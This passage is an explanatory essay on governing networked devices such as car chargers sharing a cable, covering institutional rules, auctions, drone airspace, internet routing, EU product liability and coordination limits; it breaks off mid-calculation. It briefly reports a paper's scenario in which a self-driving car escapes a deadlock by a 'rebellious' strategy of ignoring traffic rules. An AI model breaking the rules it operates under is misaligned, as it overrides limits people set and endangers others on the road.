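A rota with swaps also needs someone to record offences, hear complaints and change the rules. Pitt and colleagues wrote six of Ostrom's eight principles in the Event Calculus, a logical language for stating which events make a fact start or stop being true. One such rule for the street might read: "If the monitor reports household h, and h has no offences, then h has one offence." A program can apply it as soon as a report arrives.

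Pitt and colleagues distinguish between an agent's physical ability, permission and institutional power to act. Any charger on the street can physically start at midnight, but only fourteen have permission. Only the monitor has the institutional power to turn a breach into a recorded offence, so the same report from anyone else has no effect. Following Ostrom, Pitt and colleagues also arrange the rules in three levels. From lowest to highest, operational rules set who charges when, collective-choice rules set how households may change the rota, and constitutional rules determine who takes part in choosing. Lower-level rules are easier to change, while the stable rules above them let everyone know what to expect.

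In each round of Pitt and colleagues' model, agents request a share of a common pool, receive an allocation and then take what they want, which may be more than their allocation, by mistake or on purpose. Where the pool depends on the agents' own supplies, they contribute to it before making their requests. Pitt and colleagues built a test program to run institutions under the formalised principles and judged the institutions by how long they lasted and how many members they kept. They chose endurance over the best possible allocation in any one round because a shortsighted user may do very well until the resource is gone. They found that the principles helped institutions last longer and keep more members. They also examined the resources needed to apply the principles, such as those used for monitoring, which a group has to weigh against how often its members break the rules.

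From this they conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring electronic institutions, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a simulation. A simulation can show that the rules suffice against the kinds of misbehaviour that programmers gave the agents, but a real owner may cheat in a way no programmer thought of.

Rules that a machine applies literally also leave gaps. *Governance in Adaptive Normative Multiagent Systems for the Internet of Smart Things* (Viana, Caetano and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario in which three self-driving cars meet at an unmarked crossing in Brazil. Each car must give way to any car on its right, so the first must wait for the second and the second for the third. The third has no car on its right, but it is turning left and must yield to the first, which is coming towards it, so all three wait. In the scenario, the second car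 gets through because it follows a "rebellious" strategy of ignoring the rules, and the others let it go. The paper reports no experiment, but drivers in such a deadlock have a clear incentive to break the rules, because whoever does so goes first. Neighbours who see the same deadlock every week can add a rule to resolve it, provided they have a procedure for doing so.

### Recommendations, refusals and repeated passes

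Bigger groups need some way to see the total. Diaconescu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the lower levels of a hierarchy have detailed information about a small area, while the higher levels have an overview of the whole system without the details. Most organisations let the higher level overrule the lower one. Under bottom-up authority, the higher level only publishes a recommendation, and each device's owner or software decides whether to follow it. A third scheme, which they call "yoyo", passes plans up and down repeatedly until they fit.

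In one of their examples, software agents schedule household appliances and car charging this way. Each agent has several plans its owner would accept, and the agents form a tree. Starting at the bottom, each agent picks the plan that best evens out the load so far and sends the running total upwards. The agent at the top sends the full total back down, and the agents choose again.

Suppose every charger on the street can start at midnight or at three, except the early driver's, which must start at midnight. The nineteen flexible chargers choose one after another, each taking the emptier period, so ten start at midnight and nine at three. The early driver's charger is added last, making the split eleven and nine, or 77 kW and 63 kW. On the second pass, one of the flexible chargers at midnight moves to three, and the load is 70 kW in both periods. The chargers have to move one at a time, because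 if all ten flexible chargers at midnight responded to the same total and moved together, nineteen would start at three and draw 133 kW.

Coordinating devices through a tree of agents requires less disclosure than a central scheduler does, because most agents receive only sums. The agent directly above a single charger still receives that charger's plan. An agent's position in the tree also matters. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that a large factory that chooses last can create a peak that the small households below it cannot offset. Finding the best combination of plans takes too long for large groups, so the agents use a good one instead.

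Owners can choose how to weigh their own convenience against the common goal, and a utility may pay them to accept more inconvenience. Diaconescu and colleagues also consider letting the lower level refuse. A "soft no" gives reasons that the higher level may ignore, while a "hard no" is final. The hard no protects local knowledge that the higher level lacks, but the lower level can falsely claim to have no capacity left.

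### Why owners exaggerate, and how payment can stop them

The street has the same problem with urgency, because a household can get priority for free by claiming it must leave at 3 a.m. Once fifteen households make that claim, it no longer helps decide who should go first. Payments can make truthful reporting each household's best choice, without anyone having to watch driveways.

The economist William Vickrey set out the principle in 1961. Each household privately bids what an early turn is worth to it tonight. The fourteen highest bidders get the early turns, and each pays the fifteenth-highest bid, which is the highest losing bid. Suppose the early driver bids £3, the fourteenth-highest bid is 25 pence and the fifteenth is 20 pence. The early driver and the other thirteen winners each pay 20 pence.

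Suppose a household values an early turn at only 10 pence but bids £1 to look urgent. It wins and pushes the 25-pence bidder into fifteenth place, so the price rises to 25 pence and the household pays 15 pence more than the turn is worth to it. Bidding too low doesn't help either. The early driver would still pay 20 pence if she bid 50 pence, and she would lose her turn if she bid 10 pence. A household's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it can do no better than to bid its true value.

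The proof assumes that each household wants only one turn and that neighbours don't coordinate their bids. If the street divided the money it collected equally, the household with the fifteenth-highest bid could increase its own refund by bidding more. The street can avoid this by calculating each household's refund only from the other nineteen bids.

A serious objection is that bids measure willingness to pay rather than need. A nurse on a low wage may need her car more than a wealthy neighbour who outbids her. The street could instead give every household, rich or poor, four urgent nights a month. This would discourage false claims, because a household that wastes a night has fewer left, but households might still make false claims in the last week of the month to use up nights they have left.

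### Drone operators who share their flight plans

Drone companies already coordinate this way. Air traffic controllers cannot talk to thousands of small drones, so operators use competing service providers, each managing its own customers' flights. A standard from ASTM International sets out how the providers avoid conflicts between flights. Each planned flight reserves a block of airspace for a set time, and a shared index lists which providers have plans in which area, but not the details of those plans.

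Suppose provider A wants a corridor over a park from 10:00 to 10:05. The index shows that provider B has a plan there. A asks B for the plan, finds that the two flights overlap, and moves its own to 10:06. To register the new plan, A must prove that it holds the latest version of every other plan nearby. If provider C has added a flight in the meantime, A's registration fails and A must check again. Providers therefore get the information they need before they act, and no controller assigns the routes.

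The legal basis is more developed in Europe than in the United States. The EU's U-space regulation has applied since January 2023. Drone operators in a U-space area designated by a member state must use a certified provider, which checks each flight for conflicts before authorising it. The US Federal Aviation Administration began with individual approvals, such as those that let the delivery companies Zipline and Wing share airspace near Dallas in 2024. In August 2025, it proposed general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight and for the providers that support them.

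In U-space, when two flights have the same priority, the one requested first gets the airspace, so a firm may reserve more than it needs. Flight plans record only intentions, so other protection is needed for drones that the wind blows off course and helicopters whose pilots haven't shared a plan.

### Internet routes that networks accept on trust

The internet has run for decades with even less supervision. It consists of more than 55,000 separately operated networks, according to *Uncertainty is key* (2017), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The basic protocol gives operators no way to verify that an announcement is genuine, and false routes spread just as correct ones do. *Uncertainty is key* describes operators as navigating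 by subjective maps drawn from hearsay.

In 2008, Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad. YouTube's own route covered 1,024 addresses, including those 256, and routers use the route that covers fewer addresses, so traffic from around the world went to Pakistan. Many users could not reach YouTube for about two hours, until its engineers announced narrower routes of their own and the Pakistani company's international carrier withdrew the false one.

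HIIG argues that operators cooperate partly because every network depends on a reliable routing system that none can maintain alone. Interconnection also creates lasting relationships in which trust can grow. Operators pool measurements to see how the network looks from elsewhere. Many have since adopted signed records that show which network may announce a block of addresses, but these records don't verify the whole path.

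Internet routing is good evidence that a huge network can work without a central authority and that its members can repair a mistake together. It is weaker evidence for physical devices, which can be damaged before anyone repairs the mistake. Two hours without YouTube did little lasting harm, but an overloaded cable can be ruined in that time, and two drones can collide in a second.

### Many centres of decision, and the people they leave out

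Network operators, standards bodies and governments all make rules for the internet, and none of them commands all the others. Political scientists call this polycentric governance, an arrangement in which many centres of decision are formally independent but take account of one another. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford recommends it for connected devices. He would let industry groups, service providers and states such as California develop rules for the parts they know best, with common standards and baseline rules to stop free riders. He argues that an institution's size should match its task, citing fieldwork in Indianapolis in which medium-sized police departments outperformed smaller and larger ones. Because the finding concerns policing, it supports the general idea but doesn't show how large a group of chargers should be.

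Diaconescu and colleagues suggest that the levels could share authority over electricity, with a government setting technical standards such as voltage and frequency and each local grid setting its own internal prices. Conflicts are harder to avoid when people cross boundaries. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient registered in one country who asks for a vaccination in another. The software has to combine several eligibility policies, which may contradict one another and change at short notice. Shackelford acknowledges that polycentric systems can suffer from gridlock and fragmentation, and that small communities may ignore the wider effects of their actions.

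The street could do so without breaking any of its own rules. Suppose ten streets share a substation with 800 kW to spare, and each follows the plan of fourteen and six. Every cable is safe, but together the streets draw 980 kW at midnight. If each switched to ten and ten, they would draw 700 kW. No street has a reason of its own to switch, because its cable is already safe and switching would leave four fewer of its cars full at three. Ostrom's eighth principle addresses this by nesting the streets in a larger group, but somebody has to notice that they share a substation and bring the streets together.

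Another danger is that a group may exclude newcomers even when it has room for them. The cable can charge fourteen cars before three and fourteen more before six, so the twenty members could admit eight more. They may still prefer not to, because every new car means more late turns for everybody else. Ostrom's clear boundaries help a group last, but they also give it a respectable reason to exclude people. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a study of groups that combine people and AI, argues that such groups need explicit rules on whom they admit and exclude, and disciplinary procedures that members can appeal. A group that writes its own admission rules has little reason to make them generous, which is an argument for some outside law on how private groups make rules.

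The same study warns of capture, citing the "iron law of oligarchy", the tendency of even democratic organisations to come under the control of a few people who run them for their own benefit. Software agents make this easier. If one manufacturer supplies fifteen of the street's twenty chargers and its software votes on the owners' behalf, the manufacturer controls three-quarters of the votes without owning a house there. It could change the rota to suit a company that pays it for flexible demand. *Self-governing systems* therefore asks whether an AI agent works for the group's members or for somebody outside it, and requires that members can withdraw their consent. However, a household that leaves the rota can still start charging at midnight with everyone else unless the shared cable has an enforced limit.

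## Liability, investigation and revisable rules after unforeseen outcomes

All the approaches described so far require somebody to know something in advance, if only which quantity to limit. Some failures will happen despite all of them, but a government can still decide beforehand who pays for such a failure, who investigates it and how the rules change afterwards.

### The case for preparing to be surprised

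A rule on who pays for damage can cover events that nobody imagined, because it doesn't have to list them. For example, a law that makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products doesn't have to describe the damage. Such a rule is also easier to agree on before a failure, because afterwards each party knows which rule would favour it.

Liability can also put private knowledge to use without anyone collecting it. Suppose a charger maker knows that a £200,000 change to its software would prevent about £500,000 of damage. If the maker has to pay for the damage, it saves about £300,000 by making the change, and no regulator has to learn either figure or read the code.

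Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, a review for an engineering safety programme, argue that regulators can navigate complex systems but not control them, and that the illusion of control is particularly dangerous. One of their examples is a lightning strike that caused a British power cut in August 2019. The electricity network responded as intended, disconnecting over a million customers for about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, and half of them could not restart until a technician arrived. Train companies cancelled 371 services. Somebody who had compared the trains' settings with the grid's might have predicted this, but nobody did so in time, so the surprise was probably a failure to pool facts.

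### The responsibility gap on the charger street

Suppose the transformer that supplies the street has the same 100 kW to spare as the cable. Throughout the winter, all twenty chargers start at midnight and together draw 140 kW, which slowly damages the transformer's insulation. The transformer fails at half past two one morning. A voltage surge ruins £6,000 worth of appliances in eight houses, and a new transformer costs £30,000. The early driver leaves at three with 17.5 kWh instead of 21, has to stop to charge, and misses her flight.

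Everyone had followed instructions. The maker had met the product rules, the electricity supplier had offered the cheap night tariff that the government wanted, the households had set their chargers to use it, and the network company had sized the transformer to the planning standard of the time.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Applied to a network of devices, the argument runs as follows:

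1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controlled the devices' combined behaviour.
3. Nobody could have foreseen it.
4. The devices cannot deserve blame themselves, because they don't understand what they do.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame, even for a harm that would normally have a culprit.

The claim about control is fairly convincing here because each household controlled 7 of the 140 kW, and the network company controlled the transformer but none of the chargers.

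The claim about foresight is weaker. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child she will hit, but people still blame her because she could foresee that kind of accident. Similarly, nobody predicted that this transformer would fail on that night, but a charger maker or network company could have foreseen the danger, since the British government expected chargers to start together and required a random delay for that reason. The claim is much stronger for the nightly swing in load, which no manufacturer's tests had revealed.

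### When everyone contributes a little

The transformer case raises another difficulty, which would remain even if all the parties had known exactly what would happen. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980.

Courts often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If one of the twenty households had not charged its car, the other nineteen chargers would still have drawn 133 kW and overloaded the transformer, so no single household's charger made a difference. If only fifteen households charge each night, just enough to overload the transformer, then removing any one of them would prevent the overload. Each household is now a cause under this test, although it has done exactly what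 it did when twenty were charging.

Legal theorists have a broader test that avoids this result. It counts an act as a cause if the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any fifteen chargers are enough, and each is necessary to its set of fifteen, so all twenty households contributed. The test doesn't determine how much each household should pay.

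Judge and Elahi suggest exploring joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who may then seek contributions from the rest. The victim does not have to work out each party's share. But they warn that whoever has money, such as a public body, may end up paying while private firms keep the profits.

Splitting the bill can remove the maker's financial incentive to prevent the accident. If the maker, the supplier, the network company and the households each pay a quarter of the £500,000, a £200,000 software change saves the maker only £125,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That would restore the maker's incentive, but a court or legislature has to know who that is, and the facts it needs are scattered among the parties.

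### Paying, watching and choosing to deploy

Strict liability requires payment without proof of fault, so a maker may have to replace eight households' appliances even if it did nothing wrong. Schulz and Dankert (2016) describe one justification for such liability in *'Governance by Things' as a challenge to regulation by law*: the person who increases a risk and enjoys its advantages should bear its costs. On German roads that person is the car's owner, and they expect autonomous driving to shift more claims towards manufacturers. The principle is harder to apply on the street because everyone gained something. The maker sold chargers, the supplier sold electricity at a quiet hour, and the households saved money.

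A duty to monitor can apply even when an outcome was unforeseeable. Even if nobody could have predicted the overload in October, a meter on the transformer would have shown it after one night. The network company could then deserve blame for doing nothing until the spring. The duty has to include looking for problems, because a company responsible only for what it knows may prefer not to install the meter.

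People can also be responsible for deploying something whose behaviour they cannot foresee. A company that releases a thousand delivery robots may not know what they will do, but it is aware of this and chooses to release them anyway. But a company that starts with ten robots, limits their speed and insures against harm to the public has acted reasonably even if something goes wrong. This argument works well for a fleet with one operator. It is much less persuasive for the street, where twenty households each bought a charger and nobody decided to put all twenty on one transformer.

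### What the EU's product liability law now covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, applies strict liability to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes three changes that matter for connected devices.

Software now counts as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

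Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, so the maker of a connected charger remains responsible for its software long after the sale.

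The law treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. If a charger relies on its maker's server to choose when to start charging and the server sends a dangerous schedule, the maker can be liable, just as it would be for a faulty wire.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use together with it. This could help the households if a court decides that neighbours' chargers are "used together" because they share a transformer, although the wording more clearly describes a thermostat and a heater in one home.

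If the street were in the EU and a court found the chargers defective, the directive would treat the losses as follows:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appliances in eight houses | Yes | They are private property |
| The transformer | No | The network company uses it only for business, and only natural persons have a right to compensation |
| The early driver's missed flight | No | It did not result from an injury or from damage to property or data |
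| A charger that burnt out | No | The law excludes the defective product itself |

Electricity also counts as a product, as it did under the old law. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable as a producer of electricity after excess voltage damaged a customer's appliances. The eight households might therefore have a better claim for the surge against the network company than against the charger maker.

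The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including knowledge that became available while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence in certain cases. A manufacturer could hardly use it for simultaneous starts, because governments have written about them for years. Where the defence does apply, the victim bears the cost of an event that nobody imagined.

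### Proof when the cause is obscure

Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose what it knows. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

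A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the threshold easier to meet.

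These rules help when a defect exists and the evidence is hidden in a company's files. They help less with the chargers on the street, because a court might read every file and still conclude that each charger was as safe as people could expect. If a court finds a product defective, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. When several companies are liable, each can be liable for the full amount, so the directive takes the approach that Judge and Elahi suggest exploring for regulation.

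Germany has gone further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts there can also order suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities outside the case to disclose evidence. A court-appointed expert can examine source code before the opposing side sees it. A judge could then bring together much of the knowledge that nobody had combined before the transformer failed. However, third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption against the defendant.

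### A late start and an abandoned companion law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and many were slow. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve more states as having draft laws. Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted thirteen states without significant reported progress, including France and Spain. As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

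The delay matters because an EU directive generally creates no duties for private companies until a country puts it into national law. The old rules also still apply to products already on the market. Two neighbours with identical chargers, one bought in November and one made and sold the following January, could have different rights after the same surge.

Britain, which has left the EU, still uses rules based on the 1985 directive. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products. It expects to report late in 2027.

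The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* says the proposal would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims that somebody's fault led an AI system to cause damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims outside product liability. To recover the cost of its transformer, the network company will usually have to prove that somebody was careless, even if the chargers' software counts as AI.

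### Rules that execute themselves

After an accident, a manufacturer or regulator may put a new rule into the devices themselves. Schulz and Dankert point out that such a rule works differently from a law. The device enforces it before anyone can break it. A driver can ignore the law on seat belts and risk a fine, but if the car won't start until she buckles up, she can't set off without doing so.

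Such rules can take effect very quickly. Germany argued for years over a national minimum wage before introducing one in 2015. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, set a minimum for its users worldwide by changing its code, without debate in any parliament. Schulz and Dankert say the change pushed some low-skilled workers out of the market, because they could no longer offer their work at a price anyone would pay.

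The main worry is that programmers must decide on exceptions in advance. A judge interprets a law while applying it, drawing on a sense of fairness that nobody has fully written down, and can excuse someone who broke it in an emergency. By contrast, if a street's car chargers are programmed not to start before midnight and a wildfire breaks out nearby at eleven, the households cannot charge their cars first and justify it later.

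Schulz and Dankert overstate the difference when they say that algorithms always use explicit knowledge, because machine-learning systems learn patterns that no programmer wrote down. Designers can also build in exceptions, such as the button that cancels the British random delay. But somebody has to decide who may press the button and for what reason, and at present the manufacturer often does.

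They therefore propose second-order regulation, in which the law regulates how private rules built into devices are made instead of regulating each behaviour directly. Their example is the no-fly zones that some drone makers voluntarily programmed into their products. The law could instead require drones to use maps that a public body maintains, and let landowners choose whether to admit delivery drones. Later experience supports the idea, because a company can remove a voluntary safeguard in a software update. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, removed its enforced no-fly zones in the United States and left pilots with warnings.

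Schulz and Dankert would reserve this kind of law for important interests such as health care and driving. They leave open whether it should apply to the software, the standards behind it or the principles its programmers follow. That is a large gap because, for example, most households would learn nothing from a charger's published source code.

### Rules that state goals and rules that expire

Other reformers want to alter what rules require or how quickly they change. *Inside the Pyramid* (Smith, 2022) contrasts a prescriptive rule, such as a 70 mph speed limit, with a goal-based rule, such as "drive prudently". Prescriptive rules suit an aircraft propeller because engineers can list its dangerous failures. Where no such list exists, regulators can ask a company for a safety case, an argument with evidence that its system is safe enough to use. Smith wants companies to keep revising the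 safety case during operation because otherwise it becomes paperwork that nobody reads.

Agile governance borrows from software development, where teams release something small, see how it works and change it. *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) presents it as a response to the "pacing problem", the gap between slow lawmaking and fast technology. Agile governance uses tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire after a set period. It also relies on soft law, such as professional codes and voluntary standards. Nobody can enforce soft law directly, but insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore it.

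The approaches can be combined, but each changes something different:

| Approach | What the law sets | Example for the charger street | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | A specific action | Wait up to ten minutes before starting | It fits only the hazard its authors expected |
| Goal-based rule | An outcome | Avoid overloading local transformers, as far as is reasonably practicable | Somebody must hold the duty and have the means to meet it |
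| Agile governance | A way to revise rules quickly | The delay rule expires after three years unless trials support it | Frequent changes are costly for manufacturers |
| Second-order regulation | How companies write rules into devices | Consult network companies on default hours and provide an emergency override | Officials must decide which private rules affect the public enough |

Despite its appeal, the goal-based rule makes it hard to name a duty-holder, because the charger maker cannot monitor the transformer and the network company cannot change the chargers. A legislator could give the network company both the duty and a right to send limits to chargers, but that would be a return to central supervision or operating limits.

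Revising a rule quickly also has less effect on hardware than on software. Germany had to retrofit hundreds of thousands of solar inverters after its 50.2-hertz rule had been in force for years. By contrast, the maximum random delay on British chargers can be adjusted remotely, so a new limit can reach chargers that are already installed.

### Recorders, investigators and recalls

People need to know what happened before they can sensibly revise a rule. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and since July 2024 the EU has required every new car sold there to have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash.

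Ordinary records from the street would take up little space, since a reading every ten seconds from each of twenty chargers adds up to 57,600 readings in eight hours. They would show that the transformer was overloaded every night, but they would be too coarse to explain why the load swings only on some nights, which depends on a few thousandths of a second. A better recorder would measure very often, overwrite its data continuously and keep only the seconds around a sudden fall in voltage. Keeping so little data would also reveal less about when people leave home. The chargers' clocks would have to agree to within about a thousandth of a second, or investigators could not tell which charger reacted first.

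Judge and Elahi support recorders but expect them to be too demanding for some highly connected systems. They add that even a complete record may not settle who caused the harm. For example, the log of the twenty-charger night would show exactly what happened, but no single charger made the difference.

Investigators also need independence, because the party with the best data may have the most to lose. After the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, its operator, Cruise, left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators and later paid penalties for the omission. Judge and Elahi cite a much worse case, in which the British Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers using evidence from a faulty accounting system while people within the organisations involved concealed the system's errors.

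International aviation rules keep safety investigations separate from blame, so that crews and companies have less reason to stay silent. Strict liability fits this arrangement fairly well because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding carelessness. It still has a reason to hide a defect.

A recall can then spread the correction, as when Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the month after the accident by changing their software. Under the EU directive, a better update does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective, so a manufacturer can improve its product without admitting fault. But a court must take a recall into account, which may make companies hesitate to announce one.

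A recall also requires a faulty product. If the investigators conclude that every charger on the street was sound, they can only recommend changing what connects them, such as the tariff, the default charging hours or the size of the transformer. Somebody must have the authority to make those changes across several companies. California's regulators also began looking into the robotaxi stoppage in San Francisco, where traffic signals, cars and remote staff had all played a part.

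### When the first failure is too many

Learning from failure works best when failures are small and fairly common. If thousands of streets have chargers, network companies can learn from the first few burnt-out transformers how to protect the rest. A country has only one national grid, and years without a disaster are limited evidence that it is safe. If no failure has occurred in n independent nights, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the nightly probability of failure is about 3/n. Ten years without a failure, or roughly 3,650 nights, are therefore consistent with a nightly probability as high as about 1 in 1,200, which is about one failure every three years. This calculation also assumes that the grid has not changed, but the number of chargers on it grows every month.

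Liability also becomes less effective when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A maker with £10 million in assets can lose no more than £10 million, whether its chargers cause £10 million or £1 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance and compensation funds can help, though money cannot reverse a death caused by a hospital losing power. The German parliament has asked its government to examine a privately funded compensation fund, as well as insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

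A regulator might respond by banning a technology until its makers prove it safe, but Judge and Elahi caution that precautions carry their own risks. They report that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, changes in airport security and passengers' behaviour led Americans to drive instead of fly, causing an estimated 1,595 additional road deaths in the following year. A less drastic course is to keep the first failure small by trying new devices on a few streets, within a fixed limit. The limit has to be set before the trial starts, by people who already know which outcome they must prevent.

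## Can dispersed knowledge be brought together in time?

Supporters of central supervision expect the centre to be able to gather the scattered facts about a network. They predict that investigators will usually find, after a failure, that somebody already had the missing fact, and that networks with more meters and faster links will fail less often. Supporters of local decision-making expect facts to lose detail or go out of date on the way to the centre, as Hayek argued, and the worst failures to be over before the centre can respond. They predict that devices reacting to their own measurements will do better than devices waiting for instructions.

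Both predictions depend on timing. A fact is useful to the centre only if

time to measure + time to send + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

On the charger street, an overloaded cable might take half an hour to overheat, so a company that reads the meter every minute has plenty of time to respond. The voltage swing starts too quickly for the company to respond this way.

### Two robots and one crate

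However fast their links are, two machines cannot be certain of coordinating an action through messages that may be lost. Suppose two warehouse robots from different companies have to lift a long crate, one at each end, and communicate by radio messages that may not arrive. If only one lifts, the crate tips over. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals who win only if they attack together and whose messengers the enemy may capture. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) says that Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978 and that it was the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

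The robots must obey two rules. Neither may ever lift alone, and neither may lift if no message has arrived, because they have no plan to begin with. The proof that they can never lift at all goes as follows:

1. Suppose some procedure does make both robots lift. Among all the exchanges that end this way, pick one in which the fewest messages arrive, and call that number n.
2. Look at the last message to arrive. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so it cannot tell whether the message got through.
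3. Now suppose that this message and all later ones disappear. The sender has received exactly what it received before, so it still lifts.
4. The other robot must then lift too, since neither may lift alone. But only n − 1 messages have arrived, and n was supposed to be the smallest number that works.
5. The number n cannot be zero either, because of the second rule. So no such procedure exists.

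Confirmations don't help. If the second robot confirms the plan, it doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived, and if the first robot acknowledges that confirmation, it doesn't know whether its acknowledgment arrived.

Halpern and Moses connected this result to common knowledge. They proved that whenever two generals following a correct procedure attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* summarises their other step, which is that where delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also have done so without communication.

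### Ways around the impossibility

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that the problem arises only when a task requires common knowledge and the messages cannot produce it. Engineers can often change the task so that it no longer requires common knowledge.

Suppose number 9's charger and thirteen others are running on the street, and number 4 wants to take number 9's place. Number 9 can stop first and then send a message, and number 4 can start when the message arrives, so the two don't have to switch at the same instant. If the message is lost, number 4 waits and some of the cable's capacity goes unused, but the load never exceeds 98 kW. This works because one of the two half-finished outcomes is harmless, unlike in the crate example, where both are bad.

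A plan made in advance also works. If both companies program their robots to lift at noon every day, the robots don't need to exchange messages as long as their clocks are synchronized. The 4.5 kW fallback rate that the chargers use when they lose contact with the scheduler is one such plan.

Allowing some slack in the timing helps only when messages always arrive, even if late. If messages can be lost, the robots cannot guarantee even to lift within an hour of each other, because the same proof applies with "lift" replaced by "lift within the hour". If every message instead takes between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, the first robot can send "lift", wait 0.2 seconds and lift, while the second lifts as soon as it receives the message. They will then lift at most 0.1 seconds apart, which a crate can probably tolerate.

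The robots can also accept a small chance of failure. If each message has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, the first robot can send six copies and then lift regardless. The second robot will miss all six about once in a million attempts. But this calculation does not hold if a single fault, such as a dead radio, blocks all six copies.

Deliberate jamming is much worse. Suppose the robots take turns sending n messages and a jammer can cut off the exchange at any point. The robots may use chance in deciding whether to lift, but they should be certain to lift when every message arrives, and the robot due to receive the first message must never lift when none arrives. Cutting the exchange one message earlier changes what only one robot has heard, so the probability of lifting has to fall from 1 to 0 in n steps, each of which is a difference between the two robots' probabilities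 in the same exchange. At least one difference must be 1/n or more. If the jammer cuts the exchange there, the crate tips with probability at least 1/n, so even with a thousand messages the risk is at least one in a thousand.

None of this is a strong argument against central supervision. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* describes the classic model as very weak, since every link may fail in every round. More importantly, a scheduler needs the twenty departure times, not common knowledge, and if one is missing it can assume an early departure. The result matters mainly for separate controllers that must act together and would do harm by acting alone.

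### Witsenhausen's two controllers

Dividing information between controllers can make a simple problem very hard, even when the controllers do not have to act at the same time. The mathematician Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with an example that fits on a few lines.

Let X₀ be the amount by which some quantity, say the voltage on a cable, is off target. It varies randomly around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, two controllers try to correct it:

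- The first controller sees X₀ exactly and adds a correction U₁, which leaves X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
- The second sees only a blurred reading, Y = X₁ + N, where N is random noise with standard deviation 1. It subtracts a correction U₂, which leaves X₂ = X₁ − U₂.

The aim is to minimise the cost

J = k² × E[U₁²] + E[X₂²]

where E means the average over many repetitions. The first controller knows everything but pays for each correction at a rate set by k. The second corrects for free but can't see clearly. If it could see X₁ exactly, the first would do nothing, the second would cancel the whole deviation, and the cost would be zero. The blurred reading is therefore responsible for the entire cost.

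The problem has only elements that engineers find easy to handle, namely quantities that add, costs that are squares and noise that follows a bell curve. If one controller did all the work and remembered what it had seen, the best rule would be linear, meaning a correction in fixed proportion to its estimate. Witsenhausen found that with two controllers the best rule is no longer linear.

In the standard test case, k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller leaves a fraction α of the deviation in place and the second responds as well as a linear rule can, the cost is

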